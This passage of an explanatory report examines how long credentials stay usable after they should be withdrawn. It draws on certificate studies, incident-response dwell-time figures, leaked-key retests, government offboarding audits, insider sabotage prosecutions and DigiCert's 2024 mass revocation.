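These are the three designs from the theory of token lifetimes, and they rank as the theory predicts. But the percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers watched certificates for about six months, while the on-chain links had accumulated over seven years and Maven's over twenty. The researchers also chose new domains because these often disappear quickly, so 2.7% is probably higher than the rate for all certificates.

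The two forms of ENS offer the fairest comparison because they do the same job. No new owner had ever replaced any of the outdated on-chain links, and their median age was 1.9 years. In the gasless form, more than 10,000 links have lost their supporting domain record since late 2025, and all of them stopped working. A one-time check would have left all of these outdated links in place. The "none" in the table follows from the design and isn't a count.

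Thottungal Valapu and colleagues dated the end of each ownership by combining registration records with daily observations of which domains were active. They generally treated a gap of 80 days or more as the end of a registration. This method cannot detect a sale in which the domain never lapses, so the true number of outdated links is probably higher.

Of 675,000 outdated certificates that the researchers tracked until they stopped being valid, certificate authorities had revoked only 4.3%, and the rest stayed valid until they expired. The median certificate remained valid for 75 days after its domain's registration ended, because most came from Let's Encrypt and had a 90-day lifetime. A 45-day lifetime would cut those 75 days roughly in half.

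When certificates were revoked, the outdated period nominally shortened by a median of 82 days, or 92%. The weak step was getting them revoked, because the former owner has little reason to request revocation and the certificate authority isn't notified when the domain lapses. The revocation rate was higher when someone registered the domain again, perhaps because some new owners looked for old certificates, but it was still only 11.6%.

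An outdated certificate is most useful to an attacker if some server still presents it. The researchers contacted each certificate's last known server daily. About a quarter of the certificates were never presented after the domain's registration ended, while 32% were presented for 60 days or more. These durations are minimums, since a certificate may have moved to another address. Servers kept presenting 7,300 certificates for a median of 49 days after someone registered the domain again.

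Outdated certificates don't prove an attack. To misuse one, the old server's operator would still have to redirect visitors, because the domain now leads elsewhere or nowhere. Many cases are probably neglect, and some "new" owners may be the old ones, who let a domain lapse by accident and bought it back. But about 40% of the domains behind outdated certificates disappeared within five days of registration. That fits people who register names in bulk and return them for a refund, or registrars who remove names used for fraud. In the second case, a suspected fraudster still holds a valid certificate for the name after the registrar takes it away.

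The risk is more direct at Maven Central, where an outdated link can let someone publish software that other programs download automatically. The researchers found 214 names under which someone published new versions after the domain had lapsed and been registered again. They did not compare the contents or signing keys of the old and new versions, so they can't distinguish a hijacker from an honest developer who forgot to renew. Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts associated with expired domains. Such publishing continued into 2026, which suggests the clean-up was incomplete.

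An owner can also lose control of a certificate while keeping the domain. Many hosting companies create the certificate and private key for their customers and never hand over the key. In *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl moved test domains away from four such platforms and continued connecting to the old servers. All four kept presenting the old certificate until it expired, and none revoked it. The sample is small and the paper doesn't name the platforms, but the result fits the low revocation rate in the larger study. A customer who wants the certificate to stop working sooner can't delete the key, but can prove control of the domain to the certificate authority and ask it to revoke the certificate. The revocation takes effect only in browsers that receive it.

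## Incident statistics: how long intruders stay before anyone removes them

The owner of a stolen credential won't know to revoke it until they suspect the theft. Most figures on how long that takes come from incident-response firms, which companies hire to investigate break-ins. These firms report dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and the intruder's detection.

Dwell time ends at detection, while the intruder still has access. In the invented timeline of Ines's stolen tokens, the intruder had access for 9 days, 6 hours and 12 minutes. An incident-response firm would record a dwell time of 9 days, because it stops counting when a colleague asks Ines about the odd message. Dwell time includes the time taken to notice the intrusion, but none of the four later steps of a withdrawal.

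### Mandiant's figures for 2025

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, gives a global median dwell time of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The table below compares this median with those for earlier years and particular kinds of intrusion. The medians for 2015 and 2023 come from a press report on Fixed Intel, and the split between internal and outside detection from one on longform.social.

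| Intrusions | Dwell time in days |
|---|---|
| All, 2015 | 146 (median) |
| All, 2023 | 10 (median) |
| All, 2024 | 11 (median) |
| All, 2025 | 14 (median) |
| 2025, the victim detected the intrusion | 9 (median) |
| 2025, an outsider told the victim | 25 (median) |
| 2025, espionage | 122 (median) |
| 2025, North Korean IT workers | 122 (median) |
| Cases involving the BRICKSTORM backdoor | 393 (average) |

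North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Their employers issue their credentials, so they don't need stolen passwords to log in. Detecting such an intruder means finding out who an employee really is.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) attributes the rise in the median stay from 11 to 14 days largely to these workers and to espionage. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%, while the share of groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. Over the same period, the share of intrusions that victims first detected themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Companies may therefore have become better at noticing ordinary intruders even though the median rose.

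Companies probably notice the clumsier intruders themselves, which leaves the quieter ones for outsiders such as the police or a security firm to find. The gap between 9 and 25 days therefore doesn't show that a company could save 16 days by improving its own monitoring.

Dwell time also includes intrusions that didn't begin with a credential. In 32% of the 2025 intrusions, the intruder got in through a software flaw, so at first there was no credential to revoke. A company that revokes credentials perfectly would still have to repair the flaw to keep such an intruder out.

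### Which intrusions get counted

These statistics include an intrusion only if somebody detects it and Mandiant investigates it. They leave out the small firm that finds a strange login, resets the password and investigates no further, which may make the median too long. They also leave out intruders whom nobody ever notices, which makes the median too short. Nobody can correct for these intruders because nobody knows how many there are.

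Better detection can raise the median dwell time. If a company installs new monitoring and discovers an intruder who has been inside for two years, that year's figures include a long dwell time that would otherwise have gone uncounted.

The median can also fall without anyone getting better at detection, because some attackers tell victims about the intrusion. Ransomware groups do this when they demand money after encrypting or stealing data. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Victims discovered 41% themselves and heard about the other 15% from third parties.

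Suppose investigators find five intrusions in one year, with dwell times of 4, 8, 20, 60 and 200 days. The median is 20 days. The next year they find five more with the same dwell times, plus four ransomware attacks in which the attackers demand money after 3 days. The median drops to 4 days, although nobody has become quicker at spotting intruders.

A similar effect may explain part of the fall in the median from 146 days in 2015. If ransomware made up a growing share of cases over that decade, the median would have dropped even with no improvement in monitoring. Monitoring probably improved too, but the medians don't show how much each change contributed. A better comparison would follow one kind of intrusion over time and exclude cases in which the attacker decided when to be noticed.

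### Long intrusions and short logs

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return without logging in normally. Intruders install it on equipment such as the gateways employees use to connect to the office network from home. Ordinary security software can't run on many of these devices, so an intruder there can go unnoticed for a long time. The 393-day figure is an average, which a few multi-year cases can raise, so it isn't directly comparable with the medians in the table.

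Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If an intruder enters on day 0 and the company detects them on day 393, the oldest surviving entries date from day 303. Investigators can see what the intruder did recently, but not how they got in or which credentials they copied during the first ten months. The problem extends beyond BRICKSTORM. The median espionage case lasted 122 days, so a 90-day log would have lost the first month or more of at least half the cases.

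If the company knows how the intruder got in, it can revoke the stolen password or repair the flaw in the gateway, whichever was used. Without the early logs to show the entry point, it has to do both and also replace every credential the intruder could have reached. Mandiant adds that a company that can't establish the scope of an intrusion may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

Missing logs can also distort the measured dwell time. Investigators need evidence to date the first access, and some intruders wipe logs or alter file dates. If the earliest surviving trace is from day 303, a 393-day intrusion could look like a 90-day one. The longest reported dwell times are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

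### The 22-second hand-off

Some intruders stay for a year, but others pass their access on almost at once. Certain criminal groups specialise in breaking in, for instance through malicious advertisements, and leave the ransomware or data theft to a second group. The median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

Kutscher explains that the group that breaks in now often installs the second group's preferred malware or tunnels during the initial infection. Previously, groups more often sold their access on underground markets, which took time. In 2025, 30% of ransomware operations started from a prior compromise (access gained in an earlier intrusion), twice the share of the year before.

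No person can respond within 22 seconds, and even an automatic response might be too slow, since Google's newer Gemini keys take about a minute to stop working after their owner deletes them. Faster revocation alone would not be enough either, because the second group may have its own way in. An administrator could revoke the credential that the first group stole and close the alert while the second group's tunnel stays open.

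The 22 seconds is the median time until the second group has access, and only for intrusions with a hand-off. The damage may start later, because that group can wait as long as it likes before using its access. A company that reacts within an hour could still prevent an attack, provided it looks for the second group's tools as well as the first's. Mandiant therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as signs that a more serious intruder may follow.

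### From detection to removal

Mandiant's headline figures don't include the time from detection to removal. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* includes a repair time for leaked keys. According to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), the median time to remediate secrets found in repositories on GitHub, the largest code-sharing website, was 94 days. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked credentials, notes that the figure is based on 141 cases.

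The 80-day difference between Verizon's 94 days and Mandiant's 14 is not the time removal takes, because the two figures measure different things. Mandiant counts from an intruder's first access to detection, whereas Verizon counts until the owner has dealt with the leak, whether or not an intruder ever used the key. Mandiant's figure also comes from targeted attacks that it investigated for its clients, while Verizon pools data from many contributors.

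A leak at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, allows a rough comparison of the two stages in one case. A contractor's employee kept internal CISA credentials, including administrator keys for servers on Amazon's government cloud, in a public GitHub repository created on 13 November 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, alerted CISA about six months later, after GitGuardian had asked for help reaching the agency. The repository went offline soon afterwards, but CISA took more than 48 hours to invalidate the cloud keys. In its own account, republished in HSToday's *Lessons from CISA's Recent Cyber Incident*, the agency blamed the delay on the complexity of its systems and their connections with partners.

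Two days is a long time to leave administrator keys working when they are known to be exposed, but the repository had already been public for about 100 times as long. Nine automated alerts from GitGuardian had gone unanswered before then. These alerts go to the person who published the secret, in this case the contractor's employee, so perhaps nobody at CISA saw them. CISA says, based on its logs, that nobody used the credentials outside its own systems.

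Figures on intruders who return after a removal are scarcer still. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM "routinely survives standard remediation efforts and system reboots", but doesn't count how often. Some ransomware groups also exploit badly configured certificate services to create corporate administrator accounts that, like some sessions and app grants, keep working after a password reset. If an intruder returns through one of these accounts, their access may have lasted weeks longer than the recorded dwell time.

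### Leaked keys that still work

With leaked keys, researchers can more directly measure the steps after someone notices the problem, because they can keep testing whether a key works. Truffle Security's median of 784 days, for instance, is the age of leaked keys that still worked when the company counted them. It doesn't show what share of owners revoke their keys, because measuring that requires testing the same keys again later.

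GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes a retest of credentials that had leaked in public GitHub code and that the company had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. Only about 9% of the credentials that had lasted until 2025 stopped working in the following year. If that rate continued, half of the remaining credentials would still work more than seven years later.

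GitGuardian also reports that 66% of keys leaked in 2023, 70% of those leaked in 2024 and 77% of those leaked in 2025 were still working. If owners behaved alike in all these years, about a quarter of keys stop working within roughly a year of leaking and few do after that, so an owner who hasn't revoked a leaked key by then probably never will.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that GitGuardian's yearly totals are a vendor's measurement, not a census, because they depend on the company's detectors and definitions. This is less of a problem for the retest, which follows a fixed set of keys. Other limits matter more. The set excludes keys that owners revoked before the company first tested them, so the share of all leaked keys that still work must be lower than 64%. The company also estimates that about 10% of working credentials give access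 to little of value. A few may be decoys that their owners published to catch intruders.

GitGuardian's results also make it unlikely that Verizon's median of 94 days describes leaked keys in general. If it did, half of all leaked keys would stop working within about three months, but GitGuardian found that only a quarter did so within a year. Verizon's median probably covers only leaks that somebody eventually fixed, or organisations that handle leaks better than most.

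Websites also leak keys. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the files that about 10 million websites sent to visitors' browsers in September 2025. They tested each candidate key with a harmless request to its service, such as asking Amazon which account the key belonged to. They found 1,748 working keys for 14 services, including cloud keys belonging to one of the world's most important banks.

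Older copies of the same pages showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. A search for keys that still work tends to miss those that owners revoked quickly, which raises the average. But the researchers looked back only five years, and the keys were still exposed when they stopped counting, which lowers it.

### What owners do when someone tells them

Some of these owners didn't know about the leak, so two research teams told them and tracked the results. Demir and colleagues sent 9,746 emails, 58% of which bounced, and reached about 1,700 websites. Within 14 days, the number of exposed keys on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number of keys that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had taken the key off the page without revoking it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

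After 172 days, 660 keys still worked. The number of exposed keys had climbed back to 1,019, probably because some sites accidentally republished their keys.

El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, studied keys left in publicly readable cloud storage. They reported 160 leaks to the owners with the help of a volunteer security organisation and monitored the leaks for five months. Owners revoked the key in 70 cases, hid the file but left the key working in 25, and did nothing in 65. One government body hid its file the day after the report, but the file was public again within a week. The body then hid the file again but still did not revoke the key, which gave access to 230 storage areas.

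| Keys tested | When | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian: leaked in public code in 2022 | January 2026 | 64% |
| Demir and colleagues: on websites | 172 days after the first notice | 56% |
| El Yadmani and colleagues: in open cloud storage | 5 months after the first notice | 56% |

The last two rows match partly by luck, since the teams studied different keys and Demir and colleagues failed to reach many owners. Still, both results suggest that about half of all leaked keys keep working for months after somebody tries to warn the owner.

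Neither team kept a comparison group of owners it didn't notify, so some owners might have acted without being notified. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) followed 129 organisations with various security problems, few of which involved keys, and sent reports about 40 of them. Eight months later, about half of the serious problems were gone, and the rate was the same whether or not the organisation had received a report.

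But a check after eight months can't show whether a report made owners act sooner. In the cloud storage study, owners fixed 26 leaks within a day of the notice and 28 more the next day. Some of the files had been unchanged for years, so it is unlikely that so many owners acted in those two days by coincidence. Notices probably prompt some owners to act quickly, while a large group ignores them.

### Why owners leave keys working

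The usual explanation for not revoking a key is that doing so might break something. GitGuardian points out that teams copy keys into build systems, several code repositories and the software they ship, and share them with suppliers. Anyone revoking a key has to find all these copies first or accept an outage. Hiding a file carries no such risk, which would explain why owners in both notification studies often did only that. But neither study observed these decisions directly, and an owner may also believe that hiding the key is enough.

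Demir and colleagues received 70 personal replies from owners, 53 of which acknowledged the problem. In 39 cases the owner had not known about the leak. About 14 owners had known, and one had scrambled the key so that scanning tools would miss it. Owners who reply are probably more conscientious than those who don't, so these numbers are weak evidence about the majority who didn't.

In nine explanations, owners said the key was safe to publish. That can be true, as with one company's key that could only add data to a single stream. The company argued that an outsider could at worst submit junk or run up costs. But several owners were wrong about what their keys allowed. A developer of software for the radio transmitters in drones and toys first said the exposed key could only read public code, then checked, found that it gave full access, and promptly revoked it.

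Owners revoked 55% of the exposed Amazon keys within 14 days, but only one Telegram key and one key for the link-shortening service Bitly. The most and least popular sites revoked keys less often than those in the middle. Demir and colleagues suggest this is because large sites use one key in many places, while small ones lack the staff or knowledge to replace it.

An unresponsive owner matters less if somebody else can revoke the credential. GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with the public logs of website certificates and found 2,600 matching certificates still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 affected organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. It then contacted the certificate authorities, and all the certificates were revoked. Demir and colleagues note that Google and Microsoft, which issue cloud keys, also respond to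 some public leaks by disabling the key or notifying its owner. Disabling a key without asking the owner removes the thief's access quickly, but it also causes the outage the owner feared.

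## Audits, surveys and court records: access kept by departed employees

Unlike the owner of a leaked key, who may not know about the leak, an employer knows when a departing employee's access should end. Offboarding, the process of removing that access, therefore fails mostly because the employer never issues a revocation or forgets an account.

### From the personnel record to the laptop

Suppose Ines resigns and the personnel office records her last day. That should prompt an administrator or a program to disable her account in the central directory, the list of users that the identity provider consults. Somebody then has to close her accounts at services outside the directory, change the passwords she shared with colleagues, replace the keys she created and collect her devices.

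Access can remain in place because personnel records still list departed workers as active, especially contractors, who are employed by another company. The Washington Times (2024) describes an audit in which the inspector general for the IRS, the US tax agency, examined a list of 18,454 contractor employees marked as active in April 2023. About 10% should have been marked as gone because their contracts were over, and 13 of those still had network access. In nearly 300 cases, investigators couldn't determine what access a former contractor might have because the IRS couldn't find the identification number it used to track them.

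Access sometimes needs to end before an employee's recorded leaving date, even when that date is correct. In 2025, IRS employees who had agreed to resign went on paid leave, typically until 30 September, and remained formally employed until then. *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the IRS did not revoke network access for staff on leave in time and did not consistently withdraw their permissions for individual systems. GAO put the details in a restricted version, so the public one gives no counts.

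Disabling Ines's directory account blocks her only from services that check logins against the directory. Those services send her to the identity provider, which rejects her login. But if she once registered at a legal database with her work email address and a separate password, the database checks that password against its own records, where her account is still active. She can log in from home the following Monday, even if she can no longer read her work mail.

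The same gap can occur within one government. *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), also by the inspector general TIGTA, concerns a data platform with more than 360 million individual taxpayer records. The IRS approves access in its own request system, but the platform runs on a Treasury Department cloud with a separate directory. When the IRS withdraws a permission, the request system is supposed to notify the platform's team, who then remove the user. The IRS had set up some users' permissions incorrectly, so no notice went out and they kept their access. Some of them logged in. TIGTA redacted the number of users. The logs showed no unauthorized access to taxpayer records, and the platform's team had found the same users in its own review.

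Unused accounts also stay open for a long time on that platform. IRS rules require disabling an account after 90 days without a login, but only the Treasury can do it. The Treasury disables accounts once a month, and removal takes another two weeks. An account that just misses one monthly round could therefore stay open for about 134 days after its final login.

Shared passwords are harder to withdraw. If Ines and three colleagues use one login for a supplier's ordering site, her employer has no individual account to disable when she leaves. Somebody has to change the password and tell the other three, which is a small nuisance and easy to put off. If nobody does, Ines can still log in, and the site's records will show only the shared name, whoever uses it.

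Ines's overnight script has the opposite problem, because her colleagues read its reports every morning and may want its key to keep working. If the administrator deletes the key on Friday, the reports stop, but leaving it active means trusting that Ines didn't keep a copy. The safe course is to give the script a new key under somebody else's control before deleting the old one, but the administrator has to know that the old key exists.

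An employer can't confirm that departing employees have returned their devices if it doesn't know what it issued. *Audit of the FTC's Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025), by the Office of Inspector General at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, examined the laptop-return records of 20 people who had left. None had enough information to establish which equipment the agency had issued and got back. Employees keep their own phones and computers when they leave, so the employer has to remove those devices' access remotely. The trade news site MeriTalk reports that the IRS had failed to do this for 23 of 52 people who had used their own devices for work and left between February and July 2025. The IRS removed the access one day after auditors pointed it out in October.

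### How many accounts auditors found open

Audits are the best evidence on how often offboarding fails, because auditors can compare a list of people who have left with the systems' own records. Several of the counts come from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and three of its agencies, the immigration enforcement agency ICE, the border agency CBP and the disaster agency FEMA. The table's ICE figures come from Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE's access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023), the CBP figures from Jamison's *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP's IT Access Control* (2026), and the FEMA figure from HSToday. The row on identity cards combines FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* with a report by The Intercept (2022).

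| Organisation | What auditors examined | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 190 people who had left | Last day at work | 159 (84%) still had access afterwards, 25 of them at least 45 days later |
| FEMA | Accounts of people who had left | Last day at work | 75% still active afterwards |
| CBP | Samples of accounts of people who had left | Prompt removal | Late for 20% of employees and 15% of contractors |
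| DHS | Identity cards of 137,375 people who had left | 18 hours | Nearly half missed the deadline |
| FTC | 13 accounts at Westlaw, a legal database | Timely removal | 5 late |
| IRS | 52 people who had left and used their own devices | Departure | 23 (44%) still had access |

These percentages can't be used to rank the agencies, because an account counts as late whether it was closed the morning after the deadline or months later. At ICE, 84% of leavers had access after their last day, but only 13% still had it 45 days later. An auditor who used a 45-day cutoff would have reported a much milder problem.

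More than 36,000 of the DHS cards, about a quarter of the total, may never have been deactivated, and a card can stay valid for up to six years. The cards unlock doors as well as computers. But FEDagent also notes that the department's records were incomplete, so some of those cards may have been deactivated without anyone recording it.

The FTC's records were wrong in both directions. All 20 offboarding cases the auditors opened were still marked as in progress, because each had at least one unfinished task. But staff had closed 10 of 12 tasks for returning office keys before the keys came back, because open tasks were distorting a headcount of current employees that another group took from the same system. Anyone checking the system for unreturned keys would have missed most of them. FTC OIG selected the 20 cases by judgement from 134 departures, so they are better evidence of how the process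 fails than of how often it fails.

At ICE, account removal starts with a supervisor's request, and supervisors are often busy replacing the person who left. The agency's backup is a script that looks for accounts with no recent logins, which catches forgotten accounts but misses any that a former employee still uses. In 2019, FEMA introduced a system that removes accounts on a person's last workday, but only if a supervisor schedules the removal in time. Three-quarters of the accounts auditors examined there still stayed active after that day.

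Removing access automatically, without relying on a supervisor, may work better. Auditors identified 1,451 users whose access to the Australian Defence Department's network had not ended as the rules required. The department now has a service that deactivates access automatically when employment ends, according to iTnews' *Defence automates IT access removal for ex-employees*. It is unclear whether the service covers accounts outside the main network. At UTSA, a public university in Texas, internal auditors found that the automatic process for disabling swipe cards did not always work.

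People who change jobs within an organisation are easy to overlook because they still need an account. At CBP, 17% of employees who moved to a new position kept access they no longer needed. FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities* reports that the agency blamed human error and its inability to track account changes accurately over time. All of the agency's 76,000 or so network users could also reach a highly privileged account and use it to change passwords and permissions, so a few days' delay in closing an ordinary account could have given its holder time to create another way in. CBP has since revoked the excess privileges.

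### Open accounts and actual use

Departed employees can't always use accounts that are still active. TheBlaze quotes an IRS audit that found 279 departed users who still had access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023. The IRS had removed all 279 from its network, which in the agency's view reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, so it would be an exaggeration to say that all of them could access tax records.

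Audits can also undercount the access that departed employees keep. Auditors usually start from the official lists of leavers and systems, so they will probably miss the contractors and subscriptions that the employer forgot.

Few audits establish whether anyone used the access. A Canadian auditor general did so in a report that the information-rights group FIPA republished. Of 25 accounts tested in one department, 13 had not been removed from the network, and someone had logged in with five of those 13 after the holder's employment ended. The department's managers checked and said the users had mainly looked at their own employment data. I suspect a fairly typical use of residual access is as mundane as a former employee fetching a last payslip.

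The FTC and IRS audits likewise found no harm from the open accounts, but that is reassuring only if somebody kept adequate logs and read them. In Australia's audit for 2022–23, 119 of 144 government bodies had no effective way to monitor whether people used their systems after leaving, according to the news agency AAP, and 53 had no policy on removing access or no deadline for it.

### A month of access at a certificate authority

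Certificate authorities work under stricter rules than most employers and must report their lapses publicly. One rule requires them to disable all of a departed employee's privileged access to their certificate systems within 24 hours. *Entrust* (Morton, 2025), an incident report by the authority of that name, describes a system administrator whose last day was 17 April 2025. Entrust revoked the administrator's physical access and company accounts and recovered the devices on time, but missed one login to a separate system for managing network equipment. It found the login in a quarterly review on 21 May, 34 days after the administrator left, and removed it 22 minutes later.

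Entrust had installed that system in August 2023, and nobody with access to it had left before. The offboarding checklist didn't mention it. One employee both removed the departing person's access and verified the removal, so nobody checked for access that employee didn't know about. The login gave no access to the systems that issue certificates, and the logs showed that nobody had misused it.

Entrust removed the access within 22 minutes once somebody knew about it, but the access had lasted 34 days because the checklist was incomplete. Entrust has since added the missing privileges to the checklist, had a second person check each removal, and made the reviews monthly. If people leave at random times, a login missing from the checklist lasts about six weeks on average with quarterly reviews and about two weeks with monthly ones, provided that the reviewers' own list includes it.

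A 24-hour limit is not unusual outside this industry. The Massachusetts Comptroller's *Deactivating User Access Within 24 Hours for Terminated, Retiring, and Extended Leave* sets the same limit for state departments and extends it to outside applications that hold their data. But most employers with such a rule don't have to publish their failures, so Entrust's report is better evidence of how a careful organisation can miss something than of how Entrust compares with others.

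### Why surveys are weaker evidence

Surveys of former employees may reveal access that is missing from employers' lists, since Ines knows about the ordering site even if her employer has forgotten it. Companies that sell password managers and identity products sometimes pay for these surveys. They profit from a large number, and they choose the question and the headline.

The wording of a survey question can produce a large number even when everyone answers honestly. "Have you accessed an account from a previous job?" covers a person who downloaded a tax form with the employer's permission, a freelancer who still does occasional work for the firm, and a salesman who copied the customer list. In the Canadian audit, all five people who logged in could truthfully have answered yes, though they had mainly looked at their own records. People who volunteer for paid online panels may also differ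 from other workers, and questions about administrators' "confidence" in their company's offboarding measure how they feel about it.

Self-reports can also miss cases. A worker who never tried the old password doesn't know whether it still works, and one who stole data has a reason to lie. A survey can reveal kinds of access that an audit misses, such as shared passwords, but its percentage isn't comparable to an auditor's count of open accounts.

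### The Akhter brothers: an hour after dismissal

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company in Washington that supplied software to more than 45 US government agencies and stored data for some of them. The company dismissed both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025, after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out what followed almost minute by minute, using approximate times.

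| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company dismisses the brothers, disables Sohaib's Windows account and deactivates his remote connection to its network |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to get in and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells Sohaib that he is still connected |
| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database, then orders its deletion |
| 4:58 p.m. | Muneeb deletes a DHS database |
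| 4:59 p.m. | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear the logs after deleting databases |
| 5:52 p.m. | End of the period in which Muneeb deletes about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | Muneeb copies about 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from a company laptop to a USB drive |

Many of the databases held records of freedom-of-information requests, and some held sensitive investigative files. Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. A jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy and other charges in May. The Justice Department's announcement of that verdict, *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, says the deletions took "several hours", but the indictment alleges that they happened within 56 minutes.

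The company withdrew Sohaib's access about as quickly as anyone could reasonably expect, but this failed because Muneeb, who had the same grievance and was in touch with Sohaib throughout, still had access. The indictment doesn't explain why. Perhaps nobody had yet ordered Muneeb's access revoked, or perhaps somebody had but the order left an open connection running, much as a session can survive a password change. An employer would need to know which it was, because a better checklist would fix only the first problem.

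Muneeb deleted 96 databases in 56 minutes, an average of one every 35 seconds. At that average pace, about seven would already have been gone if the company had cut off his access at five o'clock, ten minutes after the dismissal. Many employers would consider ten minutes prompt, and all the deadlines in the audits allow far more. Anyone who can delete other people's data has to lose access before the dismissal meeting ends, and preferably before it starts.

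Closing the network connection would not have ended all of Muneeb's access. Muneeb still had the company laptop, with the EEOC files on it, and two days later tried at least three times to get into a DHS laptop. On 24 February Muneeb drove to Texas with a government identity card. Muneeb had also copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from users of an EEOC website that the company ran, and tried them on those people's email, airline, hotel and bank accounts until December 2025. The company could not revoke these passwords because they belonged to members of the public and worked on services it did not control.

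### Sudhish Ramesh: five months after resigning

Sudhish Ramesh, an engineer, resigned from the network equipment maker Cisco in about April 2018. On 24 September, he got into Cisco's systems on Amazon's cloud and deployed code that deleted 456 virtual machines used to run WebEx Teams, Cisco's meeting and messaging service. More than 16,000 accounts stopped working for up to two weeks, and Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs, according to the Justice Department. Cisco also refunded over $1 million to customers, according to the department's earlier announcement of his guilty plea.

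Prosecutors did not explain in their announcements why the access still worked after five months, but they said Ramesh ran the code from a personal Google Cloud account, so taking back a company laptop would not have prevented it. ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that Ramesh used an AWS key. If that is right, disabling its creator's account in the company directory would not have disabled the key, as with the one behind Ines's overnight script.

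Ramesh admitted to acting recklessly, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Cisco Engineer Gets Two Years for $2.4M WebEx Attack* notes that the court documents give no reason for the intrusion. A former employee with leftover access can evidently do great damage without planning revenge.

The two cases call for different defences. About five monthly reviews of access to Cisco's cloud could have found whatever Ramesh used, but no review could have caught Muneeb Akhter, who needed six minutes. Disabling an engineer's directory account during the exit interview might have stopped Muneeb but made no difference to Ramesh.

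Neither case is much help in estimating how common such damage is. A case is prosecuted only if the employer notices the harm, traces it to a person and reports it, and prosecutors think it worth their time. Deleting a database meets those conditions far more often than quietly reading a rival bid does. The Justice Department says its specialist computer-crime section has secured just over 180 convictions since 2020, for all kinds of cyber and intellectual-property crime. In one year, 134 full-time employees left the FTC, a small agency. Dividing convictions by departures would give a tiny rate of sabotage, but that rate would mostly reflect how rarely these cases reach court.

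## Case reports: revocations that were delayed, blocked or left incomplete

Court records describe in detail what Muneeb Akhter and Sudhish Ramesh did with their leftover access, but not why it still worked. Organisations that publish accounts of their own failures to withdraw access usually explain more about the cause. In the cases below, the people in charge had already noticed the problem and decided to withdraw access, so slow detection doesn't explain the failures.

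People rarely write incident reports about credentials that stopped working on time, so these cases can show how a withdrawal stalls but not how often that happens.

### Deadlines for certificate authorities

According to *Industry Timelines for Certificate Revocation* (Davidson, 2025), industry rules give a certificate authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate in four situations: the site's owner asks for the revocation, nobody entitled to authorise the certificate did so, somebody has stolen the private key or could easily crack it, or the authority can no longer confirm that the owner controls the domain. For most other faults, such as incorrect details in the certificate, the authority should still act within 24 hours but has up to five days.

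The rules don't give extra time to customers who find the deadline inconvenient. Davidson, who writes for the certificate authority DigiCert, concludes that nobody should use publicly trusted certificates on systems that can't tolerate quick revocation. DigiCert had discovered a year earlier that many organisations do.

### A missing underscore

Before DigiCert issues a certificate, it checks that the applicant controls the domain. In one version of the check, DigiCert gives the applicant a random string, which should begin with an underscore, and the applicant adds an entry with that name to the domain's public records. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* (2024) reports that DigiCert had sometimes left out the underscore since 2019. The error affected about 0.4% of the relevant checks, or 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

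The underscore matters when a service lets users choose their own addresses under its domain and decide where those addresses lead. Without it, a user of a blogging service at example.com could choose DigiCert's random string instead of a name like "ines" in ines.example.com, and pass the check for all of example.com. Services like this normally don't allow underscores in the names users choose, so requiring one prevents this.

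People disagree about how much the error mattered. Andrew Ayer, who founded the certificate-monitoring company SSLMate, told SecurityWeek there was a real risk that somebody had used the flaw to get a certificate for another person's domain. DigiCert's experts, assessing their own company's mistake, later compared the affected domains with the attacks that people had proposed. They found that most of the attacks could not have worked, and saw no evidence that anyone had tried one. The rules require revocation within 24 hours for a fault in checking domain control, regardless of how serious the risk is.

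### From 24 hours to five days

The company's incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), gives the sequence in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert files a preliminary report of the error |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells affected customers that it will revoke their certificates within 24 hours |
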